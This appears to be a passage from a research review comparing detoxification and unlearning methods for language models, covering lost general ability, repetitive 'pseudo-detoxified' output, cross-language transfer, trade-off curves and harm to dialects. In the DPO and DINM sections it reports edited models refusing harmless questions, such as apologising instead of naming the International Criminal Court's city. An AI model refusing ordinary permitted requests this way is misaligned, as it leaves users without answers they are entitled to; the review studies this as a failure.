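Wang and colleagues compared DINM with DPO and with supervised fine-tuning on safe answers. They tested general ability with trivia questions (TriviaQA) and a summarisation task. The last column shows how varied the word sequences are in answers to harmful requests, so a lower number means more repetition.

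| Mistral-7B | Safe answers to harmful requests | TriviaQA | Summarisation | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 48.0% | 51.2% | 16.4 | 5.60 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87.5% | 10.3% | 20.6 | 4.89 |
| DPO | 93.7% | 6.1% | 17.5 | 5.38 |
| DINM | 97.1% | 42.9% | 15.2 | 4.34 |

After DPO, Mistral answered 88% fewer trivia questions correctly, but its summaries improved slightly and the variety of its text barely changed. Testing only summaries and variety would therefore have missed the drop in trivia accuracy.

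DPO doesn't always cause such a large loss. On Llama 2 7B chat, it lowered the TriviaQA score only from 55.2% to 50.1%. Mistral probably lost more because it learned to refuse everything. Wang and colleagues found that DINM could have this effect. When they asked edited models which city is home to the International Criminal Court, the models usually apologised and said they had no opinions. They don't report whether the DPO model did the same, but the safe answers in their dataset are refusals. Llama 2 chat had already learned which questions to answer, whereas Mistral was a base model without that training.

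If this explanation is right, Mistral still encoded the answers but had stopped producing them. MMLU could easily miss this change, because it compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters and ignores the probability of an apology.

On Mistral, adding DINM's extra sentence without changing any weights produced about half of DINM's safety improvement and lowered the TriviaQA score to 40.8%. The weight edit therefore did not cause all of the lost accuracy.

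### Pseudo-detoxification

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that DINM often makes a model repeat sentences. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) showed that this repetition could account for much of the apparent detoxification. The paper uses the term *pseudo-detoxification* for cases where a model's answers count as safe only because it has stopped writing anything meaningful. In one example, the edited model is asked how to hack an ATM and replies "Car. Car. Car. Car.", which a safety classifier accepts as readily as a proper refusal.

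They tested DINM and FT-M on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. FT-M is a simpler editing method that trains on safe answers without first searching for a toxic layer. To separate real changes in behaviour from broken text, they wrote a detector that flags an answer if a single token dominates it, repeated sequences cover most of it, or it ends in a loop. They counted both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures.

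With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and ten training steps, DINM eliminated nearly all unsafe answers to 50 harmful requests. But Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B then produced almost nothing except repeated text. Only Qwen2 7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition.

Dong and colleagues then varied the learning rate and the number of steps. Weak edits left many unsafe answers, and stronger edits generally left fewer but caused more repetition. FT-M showed the same trade-off, even on Qwen2. For Mistral, the DINM setting with the fewest failures used a tenth of the earlier learning rate and two steps. Choosing a setting by unsafe answers alone would have favoured a much stronger edit that broke the model.

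The failure count probably understates the damage. The detector flags only severe repetition, so it would miss unintelligible text that doesn't repeat. Every refusal of a harmful request also counts as a success, and the count doesn't measure whether the model now refuses harmless requests too.

#### Several behaviours at once

A usable model has to refuse many kinds of request, but researchers often test an edit for one request and then reset the model. Dong and colleagues instead applied ten edits in a row without resetting the model, and tested all ten requests after each edit. If the edits worked well together, failures should have fallen steadily.

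This happened only with Llama 2 7B. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B became much more repetitive. Ministral 8B wrote more unsafe answers, apparently because later edits interfered with earlier ones. Even Qwen2 7B got worse after more than eight edits. The experiment used only one order of ten requests, so the exact numbers may not generalise. However, a method that works only in some orders would be of little use.

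#### Other languages

Dong and colleagues tested whether edits work outside English by translating 100 harmful requests into Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge the answers. Human annotators checked the English and Chinese results for Qwen2 7B and agreed with at least 95% of Gemini's judgements.

| Qwen2 7B | Unsafe answers before editing | After DINM | After FT-M |
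|---|---|---|---|
| Edited and tested in English | 84 | 7 | 31 |
| Edited and tested in Chinese | 86 | 5 | 82 |
| Edited in English, tested in Chinese | 86 | 3 | 41 |

DINM worked well on Qwen2 in both English and Chinese, and an edit made in English carried over to Chinese. FT-M barely helped when the edit was in Chinese.

Qwen2 with DINM was the exception, however. On the other models, DINM was much less effective in some languages, particularly Bengali and Hindi, and in some cases editing made a model less safe. Edits made in English mostly failed to carry over to other languages, so a good result in English is weak evidence of how well an edit works in any other language.

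### Comparing methods at equal disruption

Applying a detoxification method more strongly can make a model safer but also break more of its text. This makes it hard to compare methods at one setting each, since one may look better only because it is applied more strongly. *Projecting Out the Malice* reports results for two larger models that show this difficulty. Its variety measure is of the same kind as the one in the DINM comparison.

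| Method | Qwen3-14B toxicity | Perplexity | Variety | Gemma 2 9B toxicity | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.469 | 9.67 | 5.586 | 0.424 | 15.76 | 5.401 |
| DPO | 0.292 | 9.92 | 5.348 | 0.291 | 15.16 | 5.209 |
| ProFS | 0.227 | 10.75 | 4.719 | 0.231 | 18.76 | 4.219 |
| GLOSS | 0.214 | 10.14 | 5.423 | 0.228 | 17.37 | 4.938 |

At these settings, GLOSS did better than ProFS on all three measures for both models. GLOSS and DPO are harder to rank because, on Gemma 2 9B, GLOSS had lower toxicity but DPO had better perplexity and variety. A stronger DPO run might have matched GLOSS's toxicity with less damage, or it might have done more damage.

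Researchers can compare methods by running each at several strengths and plotting toxicity against damage to general ability, which gives a *trade-off curve*. If one method's curve is lower everywhere, that method leaves less toxicity for any given amount of damage. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much damage is acceptable. *Projecting Out the Malice* varied GLOSS's settings on Qwen3-14B. Removing more directions lowered toxicity but raised perplexity, and including the early layers lowered toxicity sharply but did severe damage. Ranking GLOSS against DPO would also require a matching curve for DPO.

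Readers still need a curve of toxicity against ability when a paper combines the two into one score, because models with different trade-offs can score the same. On the S-unlearning measure that Atil and colleagues proposed, a model with a toxicity of 0.19 and an MMLU accuracy of 65% scores 0.43, as does a model with a toxicity of 0.10 and an accuracy of 61%. A company running a children's service might want the less toxic model, while a company selling a research assistant might prefer the more accurate one.

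Another solution is to give every method the same limit on disruption. Sondej and colleagues did this in their RepSelect experiments, setting the limit at a KL divergence of 0.01. KL divergence is a better basis for a limit than perplexity because any change in the model's predictions raises it, while perplexity can improve even as a model gets worse in other ways. In the table above, DPO improved Gemma's perplexity from 15.76 to 15.16 but reduced the variety of its text.

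A limit of 0.01 is strict, as it corresponds to a rise in perplexity of about 1% on text written by the original model. ProFS raised Gemma's perplexity by 19% and GLOSS by 10%, but these figures were measured on Wikipedia text, so they are only roughly comparable with the 1%.

Within the limit, RepSelect did little measurable harm. After it unlearned abusive answers, MMLU accuracy fell from 64.0% to 63.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 78.8% to 78.4% on Qwen3.5-9B and from 49.7% to 49.2% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Sondej and colleagues also tested Llama's free writing after unlearning hazardous biology. They had the models continue ordinary web passages about biology and measured the share of the real continuation's words that appeared in the output. The original model scored 31.3%, and the models treated with RepSelect, NPO, SimNPO and RMU all scored within 0.6 points of that.

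They also varied the limit on disruption from 0.003 to 0.3 on hazardous biology to produce a trade-off curve for each method. At the strictest limit, RepSelect lowered the probability of the correct answer after relearning from 16.8% to 7.7%, while every other method left it above 11% even at the loosest limit. A comparison at a single limit could not have shown that RepSelect removes more than the other methods even when it is allowed a hundredth of the disruption.

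The same experiment shows that methods with equal KL divergence can differ in how much they harm general ability. At the loosest KL limit, RepSelect's MMLU accuracy fell to 49.4%, from 71.3% for the original model in this test, while the other methods stayed between 68% and 72%. This is possibly because RepSelect changes directions that ordinary text seldom activates, so it can damage specialised knowledge with little effect on Wikipedia passages. The gap appeared only at limits of 0.1 and above, so it doesn't undermine the main results at 0.01, but it is a good reason to check a second measure of ability.

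The sweep covered biology and did not include DPO. Repeating it on abusive text, with both DPO and the representation-level methods, would give a much fairer ranking than the existing comparisons.

### Discussing and recognising abuse

A detoxified model may still have to read abusive text, for example when a moderator asks it to label comments or a manager asks it to summarise a harassment complaint. Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU accuracy do not test either skill.

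The evidence is limited to scattered examples. After ProFS, Mistral could still explain why slurs hurt people, which is encouraging. After GLOSS, Llama turned the start of a sexual assault into a theft, which would be a serious error in a summary of a complaint. DINM's refusals of harmless questions suggest that a model might also decline to discuss such subjects at all.

REPO could weaken a model's ability to moderate content, because it tries to erase the difference between toxic and harmless text from the last layer, and moderation relies on a similar distinction. The ability might survive, because a model answers "Is this comment abusive?" from the activation at the end of the question, and attention can carry information there from the comment's activations in earlier layers. DPO and NPO don't train the model to remove this distinction, but they can still make it avoid toxic words that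 it needs to quote or explain.

Researchers could easily test this by asking each model to classify labelled comments before and after detoxification and comparing the accuracy. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues already have models from both families trained on the same pairs, and these models would be a good starting point.

### Dialects and text about minority groups

Detoxification can also reduce a model's ability to handle some groups' language more than others'. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tested earlier detoxification methods on African-American English and on text containing minority identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity rose much more on both than on white-aligned English (English closer to that of white Americans), and stronger detoxification widened the gap. Crowdworkers also found that the models wrote worse continuations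 of prompts in African-American English.

The dialect and the identity words were correlated with toxicity in the data, so the detoxification methods often treated them as signs of toxicity and steered the models away from both. The paper argues that such a model pushes people to change how they write or hide their identity.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found a similar pattern with tweets. The original model already predicted African-American English less well, and detoxification increased the difference. Toxicity classifiers were also more likely to label these tweets as toxic. The detoxified model's continuations of African-American English prompts still had higher toxicity scores, but classifier error may explain some of that difference.

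Classifier bias makes the loss of a dialect unusually hard to notice. If a classifier mistakes the dialect for toxicity, a model that stops writing in it gets a better toxicity score.

Both studies predate DPO, NPO and RMU, so their results may not apply to these methods, but there are reasons to expect a similar problem. Any method that trains on the synthetic pairs could learn the mistakes of the toxicity probe that guided their generation. The prompts and many of the retain sets also come from Wikipedia, so they do little to protect informal dialects.

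Some representation-level methods also risk damaging a model's ability to handle harmless text on related subjects. One of the directions that GLOSS removes from Llama promotes "male" and "female" along with sexual terms. RMU damaged knowledge of virology when it removed hazardous biology, so using it on hostile statements about Muslims or women, as Kadhe and colleagues did, might similarly damage the model's handling of harmless text about these groups. An average over ten general benchmarks would probably not reveal such damage.

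Several comparisons cover both families of method, but with different measures of ability:

| Comparison | Output-level methods | Methods that use or edit representations | Measures of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues | DPO, NPO | RMU, circuit breakers, REPO | Perplexity and F1 on Wikipedia text, MMLU |
| *Projecting Out the Malice* | DPO | ProFS, GLOSS | Perplexity, variety, similarity to Wikipedia text |
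| Sondej and colleagues | NPO, SimNPO | RMU, RepSelect | KL divergence on Wikipedia text, MMLU, word overlap |
| Wang and colleagues | DPO | DINM | Trivia questions, summarisation, variety |

None of these measures gives separate results for dialects or for text about minority groups, so they can't show which family of methods does less harm there. Newer results from Dong and colleagues show that an edit can work very differently across languages, but they measure safety and repetition, not the model's other abilities in each language.

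Researchers could measure the dialect gap for current methods with little extra work by comparing perplexity on tweets in African-American English and white-aligned English before and after detoxification. They should repeat the comparison at several detoxification strengths, since a gap that is hard to detect at a low strength could grow at higher ones.
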